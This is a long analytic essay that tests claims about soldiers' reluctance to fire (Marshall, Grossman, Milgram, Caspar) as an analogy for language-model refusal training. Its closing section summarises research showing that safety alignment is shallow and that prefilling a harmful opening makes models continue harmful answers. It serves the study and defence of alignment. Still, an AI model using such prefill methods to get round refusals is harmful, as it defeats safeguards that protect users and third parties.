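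Private soldiers also had a chance to report non-participation during the war. A technical staff in the British army, with a Canadian wing, studied how infantry used their weapons. Between June 1944 and May 1945 it looked at more than 100 rifle companies in north-west Europe and interviewed privates as well as officers. Engen writes that these teams don't appear to have found widespread non-participation, though he grants that the absence of such comments isn't positive evidence. His master's thesis, *Canadians Against Fire* (2008), concluded that Marshall's ratio is "at the least" inapplicable to the Canadians, and the documents don't support a much stronger conclusion.

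Marshall's first battle as a field historian is also awkward for him. American Heritage quotes the Army's account of Makin Island, which two colleagues edited from his own manuscript. An engineer ran along the lagoon shouting that there were 150 Japanese in the trees, and men across the area began shooting at trees and bushes. The engineer then admitted he had only heard firing, but shouted orders to stop had no effect. According to Engen, Marshall wrote in his memoirs that he chose not to report the excessive firing at the time because he believed too little firing was the more serious problem.

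Makin was not an exception. Samuel Stouffer's team of social psychologists surveyed American soldiers during the war about the mistakes new men made in combat. By Engen's account, soldiers thought shooting before they could see a target was a much more common mistake among inexperienced replacements than freezing, and seasoned men made all these mistakes less often. If a peaceful American upbringing had kept riflemen from firing, the men most recently out of civilian life should have fired least. Shooting at a bush may not engage a reluctance to kill people, but Marshall counted anyone who fired at an enemy position, so that distinction can't explain his low ratio of fire.

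### From not firing to an inhibition

Suppose, though, that Marshall was right and about 15 percent of riflemen fired in a typical action. Engen points out that Marshall hardly ever had time to go back to a company, so he usually learned how each man behaved in only one action. His figure therefore fits two very different armies. In one, the same 15 men in every hundred always fire and the other 85 never do. In the other, each man fires in about one action in seven, depending on where he is and what happens. If each action is independent of the last, about 80 percent of the men in the second army will have fired at least once after ten actions (1 − 0.85¹⁰).

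Grossman's argument requires something close to an army of fixed types, where the same men fire in each fight, because he thinks a small minority did most of the face-to-face killing. If a man carries an inhibition from one fight to the next, it should stop him from firing in most of them.

In a HistoryNet article, Russell Glenn describes his 1987 survey of 258 Vietnam veterans of the 1st Cavalry Division. Nine of them, about 3.5 percent, said they had never fired on the enemy. In case men were hiding their own failures to fire, he also asked what portion of their comrades fired in any given engagement. They estimated about 84 percent of men with rifles and other individual weapons, and about 90 percent of men with crew-operated weapons, mostly machine guns. So roughly 16 in a hundred men with individual weapons held their fire in a given engagement, but only three or four in a hundred veterans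 did so for their whole time in Vietnam. Most of the men who held their fire in one engagement must have fired in others.

Veterans may have judged themselves more kindly than their comrades, which would exaggerate that difference. They were also estimating, about twenty years later, what other people had done during a firefight. Some were candid, however, including one who wrote that fear had kept him from firing in an early encounter and that he was ashamed to admit it.

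The veterans also explained why men hadn't fired. Medics were treating the wounded and radio operators were passing messages. Harold Moore, who commanded a battalion in a 1965 battle, was tempted to shoot alongside his riflemen but decided his job was to lead them. A man at the tail of a column in thick jungle might hear the fight ahead, but if he fired he risked hitting his friends. Some rifles jammed. Patrols sent to gather information let the enemy walk past, and so did ambush parties that were badly outnumbered. At night, good troops used grenades or mines because a muzzle flash would have revealed their position.

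Of the veterans who explained why a comrade didn't fire, 80 percent gave fear as one of the causes. They said the fear usually passed and the same man would probably fire later in the fight or in the next one. Others described men who stayed behind a log under heavy fire and shot back as soon as artillery distracted the enemy, which is hard to call a failure.

Glenn's article includes one clear case of an inhibition. A medic who was a conscientious objector went on operations unarmed, and when someone asked what he would do if the enemy overran the platoon and his friends might die, he said he would not fire. Glenn concludes that personal beliefs played a part, though a much smaller one than Marshall claimed for the earlier war.

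Engen gives a similar list of possible reasons why soldiers didn't fire in the Second World War. It includes exhaustion and informal truces on quiet stretches of the front, where men on both sides preferred not to provoke each other. He finds credible documents supporting every reason on the list except an inborn resistance to killing, for which the evidence is indirect and usually ambiguous. A speaker in War Room's *SLAM-Fest*, an Army War College podcast, said that with artillery, aircraft, tanks and mortars at work there are "plenty of reasons not to fire your rifle".

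Marshall offered some support for the inference that men held their fire because they were reluctant to kill. History News Network quotes him as saying that Army psychiatrists studying combat fatigue had found that fear of killing, more often than fear of being killed, caused men to fail in battle. This is the right kind of evidence because it separates two motives that an observer could not easily tell apart. But it concerns men who broke down, whereas most of Marshall's non-firers stayed in the line and, by his own account, faced the danger.

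### A hundred riflemen

An imaginary company of 100 riflemen shows how much these other causes matter. On a day of hard fighting, 20 of them fire, which is close to Marshall's figure. The numbers in the table are made up for illustration, but the entry for men in reserve has some basis. Leinbaugh calculated for American Heritage that a division of 13,000 attacking according to doctrine sends about 1,500 men forward, and even the companies leading the attack keep one platoon in reserve.

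| | Larger deductions | Half as large |
|---|---|---|
| Riflemen who did not fire | 80 | 80 |
| In reserve all day | 30 | 15 |
| Forward, but never had a clear target | 14 | 7 |
| Busy with other duties | 10 | 5 |
| Under suppressing fire throughout | 10 | 5 |
| Ordered to hold fire, or rifle jammed | 6 | 3 |
| **Left to explain** | **10** | **45** |

The larger deductions leave ten men, some of whom were too frightened to shoot. The smaller ones leave 45 men whose failure to shoot could be due to fear or inhibition. Marshall's figure is the same in both columns, so it can't show which deductions are right.

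His way of counting favours the right-hand column. Because one shot was enough to count as firing, a rifleman who kept his head down for an hour and then fired back belongs among the 20. Of the men held down by enemy fire, only those held down throughout should be subtracted from the 80. The men subtracted may still have an inhibition. A rifleman in reserve may be as reluctant to kill as the medic in Vietnam, and nothing that day will reveal it. The bottom row is the amount of non-firing that the other causes leave unexplained. For Vietnam, the reports of Glenn's veterans leave only about 16 non-firers in 100 to explain, and even the smaller deductions exceed that number.

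### From more firing to training

Glenn's 84 percent, which is based on recollection, agrees well with the 80 percent or more that Marshall and Hackworth reported for Vietnam, so the late end of the supposed rise from 15 percent to 90 is reasonably well supported. Marshall probably guessed the 15 percent. Nobody ran a comparable survey of American riflemen in 1945, and Glenn warned that his own results couldn't be applied to a war fought decades earlier.

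According to Chambers, Kelly Jordan's *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2002) accepts Marshall's figures for Korea but attributes them to smaller squads and additional automatic weapons rather than to better training. Marshall had said that soldiers with heavier weapons mostly used them, so adding such weapons could raise the ratio of fire. Suppose, again only for illustration, that 90 percent of men with automatic weapons fire and 15 percent of ordinary riflemen do. If one man in ten has an automatic weapon, the ratio of fire is 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 15 = 22.5 percent. If three in ten have one, it is 37.5 percent, even though the riflemen are as reluctant as before. Smaller squads are also easier for a sergeant to supervise, and Marshall himself thought supervision had helped in Korea.

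The kind of fighting also changed. Chambers traces Marshall's claim about Korea to a passage on infantrymen defending a perimeter at night. Men in that position have an enemy coming towards them, whereas the troops who crossed Normandy and the Netherlands often couldn't find anyone to shoot at.

Matthew Ford, who studies the history of small arms, defends Marshall on different grounds. The first part of the podcast, *SLAM-Fest* (Ford, Engen and colleagues, 2021), discusses whether Marshall was any use as a historian, and Ford argues that his slogan was useful whatever the evidence behind it. Engineers already knew that soldiers shot badly and wanted to design weapons that would help, but the infantry took pride in its marksmanship and didn't want to hear this. Marshall was persuasive enough to get the problem admitted. But if his book helped bring in better weapons, those weapons are another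 possible cause of any increase in firing.

Marshall's statistic may even have increased firing directly. Spiller told American Heritage about a new American lieutenant who was with a South Vietnamese patrol when it walked into an ambush in 1971. The experienced soldiers took cover and tried to get their bearings, but the lieutenant jumped up and fired his weapon until an American captain tackled him. The lieutenant explained that his instructors had taught him that only a quarter of troops fire, so he had to set an example at once. His training affected his behaviour by giving him a false belief about other soldiers.

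His case suggests that proving postwar training raised the rate of fire would not be enough to show that it reduced a reluctance to kill. Training can teach a man to shoot at a likely hiding place when he can't see anybody, to clear a jammed rifle, or to stay calm in the noise. Each would increase firing by removing a different obstacle. And a man who fires may still be reluctant to kill, and be glad that he is shooting at a hedge and will never know whether he hit anyone.

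### Three explanations compared

Each explanation of the figures leads to different expectations about facts that someone could, at least in principle, have checked.

| | Strong inhibition, later overridden by training | No general inhibition, false early figure | Fear, duties and lack of targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing in other armies of 1944 | Low in all of them | High wherever the situation calls for it | Varies with ground, task and orders |
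| Who holds fire | Largely the same men each time | Few men, apart from individual objectors | Different men from one fight to the next |
| New soldiers | Fire least | No special reluctance | Some freeze, some shoot at everything |
| What increases firing | Practice at shooting people, or something like it | Nothing much needs to | Supervision, experience, clearer targets, better weapons |

The first three rows are evidence against the strong inhibition. Canadian officers complained of too much fire, most of the non-firing in Glenn's survey shifted from one man to another, and American soldiers thought new men were prone to shoot too early. The reasons soldiers gave for not firing are weaker evidence against it than they seem, because Marshall said that a man is hardly aware of the restraint. A veteran who thought his comrade didn't fire because he was afraid could have been wrong. But if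 a man doesn't notice the restraint and it leaves no pattern in who fires, it is almost impossible to tell whether it exists.

The other two explanations can both be true, and together they fit the evidence best. Marshall's early figure was far too low as a general rule, and the men who really didn't fire mostly had ordinary reasons. But discrediting his figure doesn't show that soldiers had no inhibition. A moderate reluctance that made men slow to shoot, or spoiled their aim, would hardly affect a count of who fired at least once.

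### What is left for the comparison with models

Without the 15 to 25 percent figure, there is no "before" measurement for the soldiers, so nobody can compare the rise from 15 percent to 90 with the fall in a model's refusal rate, or use it to argue that a modest amount of drill overcomes even a very strong disposition. Premise 2 is reduced to the claim that armies get most of their soldiers to fire when the situation calls for it. The Vietnam survey supports that fairly well, and the Canadian forms are consistent with it. Finding out whether soldiers had a strong reluctance to harm, and whether training overrode it, requires other evidence, such as studies that put people in a position to harm someone and vary the pressure on them.

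With models, researchers can check both of the steps that failed for the soldiers. A model that gives no harmful answer may have misread the request or may not know how to do what the user wants, much as a soldier may not fire because he has no target. A researcher can usually tell these cases from a refusal by reading the output. To check the second step, whether the change to the model caused the change in its behavior, she can compare it with an untouched copy, whereas Marshall's three wars differed in weapons, squads and terrain as well as in how the men had trained.

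Counting a language model's refusals has one of the same problems as counting the soldiers who fired. A model can answer a harmful request without giving harmful help, just as a soldier can fire a rifle without trying to kill anyone. A fine-tuned model might begin every answer with "Certainly" and follow it with nonsense, much as the men on Makin fired into empty trees. A researcher who counted only refusals would record a complete override, so she also has to check whether the answers would help the person asking.

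## How much it takes to make people override a reluctance to harm

Marshall thought the reluctance to kill came from upbringing, while Grossman thought it was inborn. Each account suggests a different way for an army to overcome it. If soldiers were taught the reluctance, different teaching might weaken it. An inborn reluctance might depend on seeing a victim's face or hearing a scream, in which case keeping soldiers farther from their targets could weaken it more than any teaching.

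### Inborn or taught

Grossman thought that animals' restraint towards their own kind keeps young males alive long enough to breed, which helps the species survive. Engen replies that natural selection doesn't work for the good of the species. A trait spreads when it helps an individual or its close relatives leave more descendants, so a male that spared his rivals for the sake of the species would tend to leave fewer descendants than one that didn't.

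Engen also doubts that this restraint is general. Jane Goodall documented one band of chimpanzees wiping out another between 1974 and 1977. Lions sometimes kill cubs when they invade another pride's territory, and apart from human hunters, the main killers of wolves are other wolves. Engen draws on Michael Ghiglieri, a biologist and anthropologist who goes further. In *The Dark Side of Man* (1999), Ghiglieri calls it "wishful thinking" to suppose that society has to teach people to kill, and says that men have an instinct to kill other men.

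Restraint can evolve without benefiting the species, though, as John Maynard Smith and George Price showed in 1973 with game theory. In a simple version of their model, two animals meet over food worth V to either of them. Each one either escalates, fighting until it wins or gets hurt, or displays, posturing and then running away if the other attacks. When both escalate, each has an even chance of winning V or suffering an injury that costs C, so each can expect (V − C)/2. An animal that escalates against a displaying one takes the whole V and leaves it nothing. Two displaying animals get V/2 each on average. If a share *p* of the population escalates, then:

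- escalating pays *p*(V − C)/2 + (1 − *p*)V
- displaying pays (1 − *p*)V/2

These are equal when *p* = V/C. If the harm from an injury is ten times the benefit of the food, one animal in ten escalates, and only one meeting in a hundred turns into a real fight.

This kind of restraint protects the animal that shows it. It should disappear when attacking is safe, and chimpanzees usually kill when several males catch a neighbour alone. So the model explains the posturing that impressed Grossman, but it gives no reason to think the animals are reluctant to hurt each other. A man who had inherited only this restraint would hold back from a dangerous fight but have no qualms about shooting a sleeping sentry.

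Ghiglieri's claim that people have an instinct to kill isn't well supported either. Engen cites American figures for 1995 showing that 53 percent of homicides with a known motive began with trivial quarrels, such as an insult or a shove. But these figures cover only people who killed. The United States recorded 19,645 murders in 1996, or about one for every 13,500 inhabitants, so almost nobody responded to an insult or a shove that year by killing someone. Fear of prison may explain some of this, but people with a strong instinct to kill would presumably kill more often.

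The Austrian ethologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt, who applied the methods of animal research to people, proposed in *The Biology of Peace and War* (1979) that people have a biological norm against killing, and that cultures add a conflicting norm that permits or requires them to kill enemies. Signals such as crying, a submissive posture or a frightened face trigger the biological norm. Cultures weaken the effect of these signals by teaching that the enemy isn't fully human, and weapons make the norm easier to override because they can kill before the victim has time to send any signal. Marshall, by contrast, believed that the prohibition itself came from culture.

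He found support in the rituals some societies use to purify warriors who have killed, which he took as a sign of bad conscience. This evidence is ambiguous, because people may also perform such rituals out of fear of the ghosts of the dead. But his account makes the useful prediction that people should be able to kill with the prohibition still in place, as long as they have permission and the victim's signals don't reach them.

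### Bodily reactions to pretend violence

Marshall described a reluctance that a man is hardly aware of, but it might still show in his body. In *Simulating Murder*, Cushman, Gray and colleagues (2012) looked for signs of it in the blood vessels. Small vessels in the limbs and skin narrow under some kinds of stress, and researchers can estimate the narrowing from blood pressure and the amount of blood the heart pumps.

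Some of the experiment's 108 volunteers performed five pretend acts of violence, such as firing a disabled handgun into an experimenter's face, bringing a hammer down on an artificial leg he wore under his trousers, and smacking a lifelike baby doll against a table. They knew beforehand that none of this could hurt anyone. A second group watched someone else perform the same acts, and a third made nonviolent movements that took about as much effort.

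The vessels narrowed significantly more in people who performed the violent acts than in either comparison group. Physical effort can't explain this, because the harmless movements were equally tiring. Sympathy for a victim can't explain it either, because there was no victim, and anyone watching would have felt the same sympathy. People seem to be averse partly to the act itself. Cushman and colleagues also found that people whose vessels narrowed more under stress were less willing to approve of harming someone in a moral dilemma.

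This is better evidence of a reluctance to harm than any count of shots. It can't show where the reluctance comes from, because the volunteers were adults whose parents had presumably told them many times not to hit people. It is also weak evidence of how strong the reluctance is. The volunteers' blood vessels narrowed, but they still did what the experimenter asked, which they knew was harmless.

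### What a rifle range trains

Grossman argues that armies overcame the reluctance to harm by training recruits on pop-up ranges. The recruit watches rough ground from a foxhole and has a few seconds to notice each silhouette, aim and fire.

The silhouette falls as soon as the soldier hits it, and the timing matters because a reward strengthens whatever came just before it. On the older ranges, the targets were bullseyes that never reacted, and the shooter learned his result later, after men in a pit marked where each bullet had struck. Isegoria's *Killology Research Group* (2005), a blog post on Grossman's work, credits the conditioning from falling silhouettes with the rise in firing from the Second World War to Vietnam.

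The American version of this training was called Trainfire. McFann, Hammes and Taylor developed and tested it for the Army at Fort Benning, Georgia, and described the work in *TRAINFIRE I* (1955). Trainfire began with a letter on rifle shooting that Howard Sarvis, of New Meadows, Idaho, sent to President Eisenhower in June 1953. Sarvis had complained in a manuscript that many American soldiers in Korea didn't fire at all, and that many of those who did were probably just as ineffective.

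McFann and colleagues quoted this complaint, but their main concern was transfer, which means using in one situation a skill learned in another. They didn't propose making men more willing to kill. Enemy soldiers rarely show themselves except in a close assault, and the signs of them are usually a flash, some dust or a brief movement. By one estimate that McFann and colleagues cite, soldiers in combat noticed fewer than a third of the targets they could have recognised. A man who has practised only on a large, still bullseye hasn't learned to find targets. The silhouettes were used so that he would learn to look for them, and they fell when hit so that he would know whether to shoot again.

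McKinnie's master's thesis, *Combat Psychology* (2016), gives an example of training that failed to transfer to combat. During the Second World War, the Soviet army trained dogs to carry explosives to German tanks. The unfamiliar smells and noise of an attack frightened the dogs, and they ran back to their handlers with the explosives still live.

McKinnie doesn't apply this lesson to another of his examples. Frederick the Great had Prussian infantry shoot at a canvas sheet about as wide as an enemy regiment, and at 75 yards 60 percent of their shots hit it. A historian estimates that in nineteenth-century battles each side hit only one or two men a minute. McKinnie infers that soldiers were holding their fire or missing on purpose. Some may have been, but soldiers in battle were also under fire and had to aim through smoke, so poor transfer from target practice to battle could explain much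 of the gap.

McFann and colleagues tested their course on new recruits in 1954. It took 74 hours, 16 fewer than the standard course, and used 34 fewer rounds of ammunition per man. The recruits who took it were better at detecting targets and at hitting the ones they detected. But the researchers didn't measure whether the recruits had become more willing to shoot a person, and they had excluded conscientious objectors, the men most likely to be reluctant.

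Such a course may also do little to weaken a reluctance to kill, if that reluctance works the way Grossman describes. The Army's 1957 field manual, as quoted by Buol (2021), who edits a marksmanship newsletter for the Army Reserve, put the foxhole targets at 50 to 350 metres. Recruits were therefore practising at distances where, according to Grossman, the resistance is relatively weak.

Repetition also tends to reduce a fear only if the repeated experience triggers it. Recruits probably felt little reluctance to shoot at a plain green silhouette, so doing it repeatedly probably did little to reduce their reluctance to shoot a person. Pretending can produce a reaction if it looks real enough, though, as it did in the volunteers who fired a fake gun into a man's face. Range training could also build a habit of firing so quickly that reluctance has no time to act, which would mask the reluctance,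 in the sense used here, rather than remove it.

The Army gradually spent less time training the habit. The original Trainfire course took 80 hours, but by the late 1970s it had shrunk to 37, according to *Evaluation of the Basic Rifle Marksmanship Program of Instruction* (Osborne, Schroeder and Heller, 1984). Osborne and colleagues saw major problems with the shorter course, including too little practice and too few good instructors. They were concerned about whether soldiers could hit what they aimed at, and didn't list unwillingness to aim at a human shape among the problems.

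### The dates don't fit

Trainfire can't explain why about half of the infantrymen in Korea fired. Marshall did his first Korean interviews between December 1950 and April 1951, before Trainfire had even been proposed. Sarvis wrote his letter more than two years later, and the Army approved the research in February 1954, after the fighting in Korea had ended. Osborne and colleagues say that the Army kept using the bullseye ranges until the late 1950s.

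McKinnie mentions silhouettes as one of the small changes in training around that time, so the Army may have been using human shapes before then. But recruits in the Second World War also did some shooting at targets set out in the field, on what the Army called transition ranges, which had a standard layout by August 1943. If that was enough to produce the Korean figure, it should also have helped many of the men who landed in Normandy.

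Much of the increase in firing rates came before the new ranges, even if we accept all the figures despite the evidence that Marshall guessed the first one. On Grossman's numbers, the rate rose by at least 35 points between the Second World War and Korea, before Trainfire, and by another 35 to 40 points between Korea and Vietnam, after Trainfire was introduced.

Following Jordan, McKinnie accepts Marshall's figures and credits the first increase mainly to changes in how the Army organised and armed its infantry. After a conference at Fort Benning in 1946, the Army cut the rifle squad from twelve men to nine. The number of crew-served weapons, such as machine guns, in a platoon rose from three to five. Men operating a gun together can see whether each of them is doing his job. Under the new tactics, squads were organised around a light machine gun and had much more artillery available to support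 them.

The way of counting may also have changed. On a forum for a science-fiction role-playing game, a user called Timerover51 quotes an Army Infantry School analysis of the Korean War. According to the quotation, 12 to 20 percent of the men in an average company fired actively and also took some initiative in leading others, while another 25 to 35 percent took some part in the firing, with varying consistency. Together these groups make up 37 to 55 percent of the company, and Grossman's figure for Korea is 55 percent, the top of that range.

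The same passage puts active firing in the Second World War at about 15 percent. If "active" meant the same thing in both wars, this should be compared with the 12 to 20 percent in Korea, and there was no increase. The quotation comes from a forum post, which is a poor source for an official document, and Marshall elsewhere claimed to have counted anyone who fired even once in the earlier war. But it gives another reason not to treat the 15 and 55 percent figures as if they were measured the same way.

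Trainfire could have contributed to the high rate in Vietnam, since most of the riflemen there had trained after the Army adopted it. But by 1967 many of them also carried the M16, a light rifle that could fire automatically. To isolate the effect of the range, someone would have to compare otherwise similar soldiers who trained on the old or new range and then fought in the same war, and nobody seems to have done this.

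### What an order can do in an hour

Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, didn't have to train people to get them to do something they clearly didn't want to do. In *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), he told 40 men from the New Haven area that they were helping to study how punishment affects memory. Each man acted as the teacher. The learner, Milgram's accomplice, sat in the next room with an electrode on his wrist. Whenever the learner made a mistake, the teacher had to press the next in a row of 30 switches, labeled from 15 to 450 volts. The switches also had written warnings up to "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two were marked only "XXX".

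The learner received no shocks, but at 300 volts he pounded on the wall, and soon afterwards he stopped answering. The experimenter told the teacher to treat silence as a mistake. The experimenter had four set replies to objections, starting with "Please continue" and ending with a statement that the teacher had no other choice. He made no threats, and the teacher could keep his small payment whatever he did.

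Twenty-six of the 40 men, or 65 percent, went all the way to 450 volts. Milgram had asked 14 Yale students to predict this percentage, and their answers ranged from 0 to 3 percent.

Milgram then varied the arrangement, and reported the results together in *Obedience to Authority* (1974).

| Arrangement | Percentage who gave the strongest shock |
|---|---|
| Someone else presses the switches while the participant does another task | 92.5 |
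| Learner in the next room, pounding on the wall | 65 |
| Learner in the same room | 40 |
| Participant has to force the learner's hand onto a shock plate | 30 |
| Experimenter gives his orders by telephone | about 20 |
| Two other teachers refuse to continue | 10 |
| Participant chooses how strong each shock is | 2.5 |
| Two experimenters disagree about whether to continue | 0 |

Engen used the 65 and 30 percent figures to argue that there is probably no real resistance to killing. The rest of the table makes that less plausible. When participants could choose the strength of the shock, only one in 40 used the last switch, so most of those who used it in the original version did so because of the experimenter. This alone doesn't show that they were reluctant, because someone who simply doesn't enjoy hurting people also has no reason to choose a strong shock. But the men in the original experiment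 also sweated, trembled and stuttered, and 14 had fits of nervous laughter, three of them uncontrollable. People who merely had no wish to hurt anyone would be unlikely to react that way.

Distance mattered too, much as Grossman and Eibl-Eibesfeldt would expect. Bringing the learner into the room and then requiring physical contact cut full obedience by more than half. Moving the experimenter out of the room cut it even further, so the reluctance to harm was evidently still there when his presence overrode it.

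### How far to trust Milgram

Critics have long argued that many participants saw through the deception, because a respectable university wouldn't let a man be electrocuted over a list of words and the experimenter's calm suggested that nothing was seriously wrong. In *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, Perry, Brannigan and colleagues (2020) examined Milgram's unpublished records and found that people who fully believed the learner was in pain were less likely to obey. The 65 percent figure therefore probably overstates how many people would knowingly give a stranger a dangerous shock. Milgram's archive also includes recordings in which the experimenter goes well beyond his four replies to keep people going.

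Ethical rules now prevent researchers from repeating the whole procedure. Burger (2009), in *Replicating Milgram*, stopped everyone at 150 volts, the point where the learner first demands to be let out. In Milgram's comparable version, 79 percent of those who passed this point had gone on to the end. Seventy percent of Burger's participants were ready to continue past it, compared with 82.5 percent of Milgram's. Doliński, Grzyb and colleagues (2017), in *Would You Deliver an Electric Shock in 2015?*, asked 80 people in Poland to press the first ten buttons, and 72 did. These replications suggest that the effect wasn't limited to New Haven in the 1960s. But they also used fake shocks, so they don't resolve the doubt about whether participants believed the shocks were real.

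The word "obedience" may also be a little misleading. People refused when Burger's experimenter reached the last reply and told them they had no choice. The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that participants continue because they believe in the scientific purpose and want to help the experimenter, so a bare command makes them less willing to cooperate. If they are right, authority works largely by giving people a justification. This would also explain why nobody continued when two experimenters disagreed, since participants could no longer tell what would help the research.

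### Real shocks and smaller reactions

The neuroscientist Emilie Caspar avoided the problem of whether volunteers believed the shocks were real by using real shocks, which were painful but safe. In *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain*, Caspar, Christensen and colleagues (2016) had volunteers take turns giving and receiving them. On some trials a volunteer could decide whether to shock her partner for a little extra money, and on others the experimenter told her what to do.

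A tone followed each key press, and participants estimated the delay. People usually judge the delay between an action and its effect to be shorter when they act voluntarily than when something moves their finger for them. Participants following orders judged the delay to be longer than those who chose freely, which suggests they felt slightly less responsible for the act.

In *Obeying Orders Reduces Vicarious Brain Activation Towards Victims' Pain*, Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2020) then scanned the brains of participants giving shocks, who could see the other person's hand twitch. Several regions that usually respond to another person's pain, including parts of the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, responded less when the shock followed an order. Participants also felt less responsible for the ordered shocks and rated them as less painful, although they knew the strength never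 changed.

Milgram's participants showed obvious conflict, as one would expect if the order outweighed a reluctance that was still at full strength (masking). Caspar's results suggest that an order also weakens the reluctance slightly (a partial gate). Both could happen in the same person. But the weaker brain response in Caspar's experiment may just mean that people pay less attention to the results of a decision they didn't make, and the experiment didn't show that a weaker response made anyone more obedient.

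### After the first killing

Overriding a reluctance to harm might become easier once someone has done it. Martens, Kosloff and colleagues (2007), in *Killing Begets Killing*, tested this by having participants drop pill bugs (small crustaceans) into a coffee grinder altered to look like an extermination machine. Participants believed they were killing the bugs, but a hidden barrier kept the bugs safe. Some participants had to put in one bug and others five, in what the researchers presented as practice. Everyone then had a short period to put in as many as they liked.

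People who had started with five bugs went on to kill more than those who had started with one, but only if they thought of bugs as at least slightly similar to themselves. If the extra practice had simply made people quicker with the machine, those who saw no similarity should also have killed more. Martens and colleagues suggest that killing causes discomfort, which people can reduce by killing again because continuing makes the first killing seem more acceptable. On this account, people who see no similarity between themselves and bugs have no such discomfort to reduce.

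Killing pill bugs is very different from killing people, and the experiment covered minutes rather than months. But if something similar happens in war, a soldier's first killing may weaken his reluctance more than all his target practice, because shooting at silhouettes gives him nothing to justify.

### Training, authority, distance and justification

Of these influences, authority has by far the best evidence. With the learner in the next room, an experimenter using a few polite sentences raised the share of people giving the strongest shock from 2.5 to 65 percent in less than an hour. Distance also had a large effect, since the share fell to 30 percent when people were in physical contact with the learner. The effect of justification is hard to separate from that of authority because the experimenter provided both. There is no comparable measurement for training, which took 74 hours or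 more. Training clearly makes soldiers better at finding and hitting targets, and it may make them quicker to fire.

Milgram's experiment took little time and effort partly because his participants had already spent years in schools and workplaces learning to follow instructions from people who seemed to know what they were doing. An army also has to get men to act while someone is trying to kill them, which no psychologist has reproduced. Much of military training is practice in obeying, so some of its effect may come from authority rather than from target practice. Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Military Training on the Sense of Agency and Outcome Processing*, found that Belgian privates with about five years' service had a weaker sense of agency than senior officer cadets, even though both groups had lived with military discipline. The difference may come from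 teaching cadets to take responsibility, but the groups could also have differed before they joined.

Quick, the author of *Killing in Combat*, commanded a Canadian company in Afghanistan in the first half of 2007. He thinks the army had drilled his soldiers thoroughly in mechanical skills but hadn't prepared them psychologically to kill. They nevertheless carried out at least 24 planned combat operations, many at close range. He cites the military historian Gwynne Dyer's view that most men aren't natural killers but will kill if others expect it of them and the social pressure is strong. Grossman could answer that the drills had conditioned Quick's soldiers without anyone intending it. Quick's account fits that explanation, but it fits equally well with the simpler one that they fought because they had the skills, the orders and an enemy in front of them.

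If that explanation is right, soldiers are a poor precedent for fine-tuning. An order influences a person at the moment he acts and needn't change him much, so it is closer to a jailbreak. The nearest counterpart to fine-tuning is the army's training, and nobody has measured its effect on soldiers' reluctance to kill.

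## How deep refusal training goes in a language model and how little removes it

Researchers can compare a finished assistant with the base model it came from and see where in an answer the two differ, which nobody can do with a trained soldier and the same man untrained.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, studied small models from two families with public weights, Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma. They found that training had mostly changed the first few words of the reply to a harmful request, and they called this shallow safety alignment. Alignment means getting a model to behave as its developers intend. In the terms used so far, this is a lack of breadth, because the restraint shows at the start of an answer and much less further in. They also tested whether the restraint is easy to remove, which doesn't follow from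 its being shallow.

### Measuring the change token by token

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far apart two models' probabilities are for the next token (a word or piece of a word). If the assistant gives token *v* the probability P(*v*), and the base model gives it Q(*v*), then

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(*v*) ln [P(*v*)/Q(*v*)]

where the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The result is zero if the two models agree exactly. It is large when the assistant strongly favours a token that has a low probability under the base model.

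In a simplified example with made-up numbers, the reply to the request for a cruel rhyme about a colleague's stammer can start in only three ways.

| First token of the reply | Assistant, P | Base model, Q | P ln(P/Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I" (opens a refusal) | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.98 |
| "There" (opens a limerick) | 0.05 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| Anything else | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.12 |
| **KL divergence** | | | **1.76** |

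Now suppose the reply already starts "There once was a clerk in our". The base model gives "office" a probability of 0.70, "team" 0.20 and everything else 0.10, while the assistant gives them 0.65, 0.20 and 0.15. The divergence is 0.65 ln(0.65/0.70) + 0.20 ln 1 + 0.15 ln 1.5, or about 0.01. This assistant is unlikely to start the limerick, but if it did, it would continue it almost exactly as the base model would.

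Qi and colleagues calculated this divergence for harmful answers to 330 requests, with both models given the same answer up to each position. In both families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, AAAI 2026) gives values for a newer Llama model, whose divergence started at about 1.8 and fell to about 0.5 within twenty tokens.

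The KL divergence counts every kind of change, including changes unrelated to harm. When Bach and colleagues looked at which tokens the base model favoured more than the assistant did, they found mostly punctuation, line breaks and other formatting. The number of such tokens fell along the answer for both kinds of request, from about 45 to 35 for harmful ones and from about 30 to 25 for harmless ones. So some of the concentration at the opening probably comes from assistant training in general, which teaches a model how to begin any reply.

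Qi and colleagues got better evidence by changing how a reply opened and observing what followed. The Llama assistant began 96.1 percent of its replies to the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they started the Llama base model's answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6 percent to 2.1 percent. The Gemma base model's rate fell from 85.4 percent to 1.0 percent. Both models had presumably learned from ordinary text that people who open with an apology seldom go on to help.

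Conversely, when the first five tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, the Llama assistant gave a harmful answer 42 percent of the time. With forty tokens, it did so 57 percent of the time.

The probability that a model gives a whole harmful answer is the probability of the answer's opening multiplied by the probability of the rest given that opening. Refusal training can therefore make a model look very safe in ordinary use by lowering only the first probability. For example, if the opening has a probability of 0.001 and the rest has a probability of 0.9 given that opening, the whole answer has a probability of 0.0009.

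### Why the training stops at the opening

Qi and colleagues blame the training material. People who write sample conversations don't naturally have the assistant give half of a harmful answer and then refuse. Reinforcement learning doesn't fill this gap, because it trains the model only on its own responses. Once a model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening that could be penalized.

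Bach and colleagues argue that refusal training is incomplete for the later part of an answer because of how the training signal spreads. An early token affects all the predictions after it, so the weights that govern the opening are adjusted by many terms of the penalty, while a late token contributes only its own term. To test this, they lowered the probability of any token that was more likely under the base model than under the assistant, at every step of the answer. The rate of harmful continuations after a harmful opening fell from 47.5 percent to 0.2 percent.

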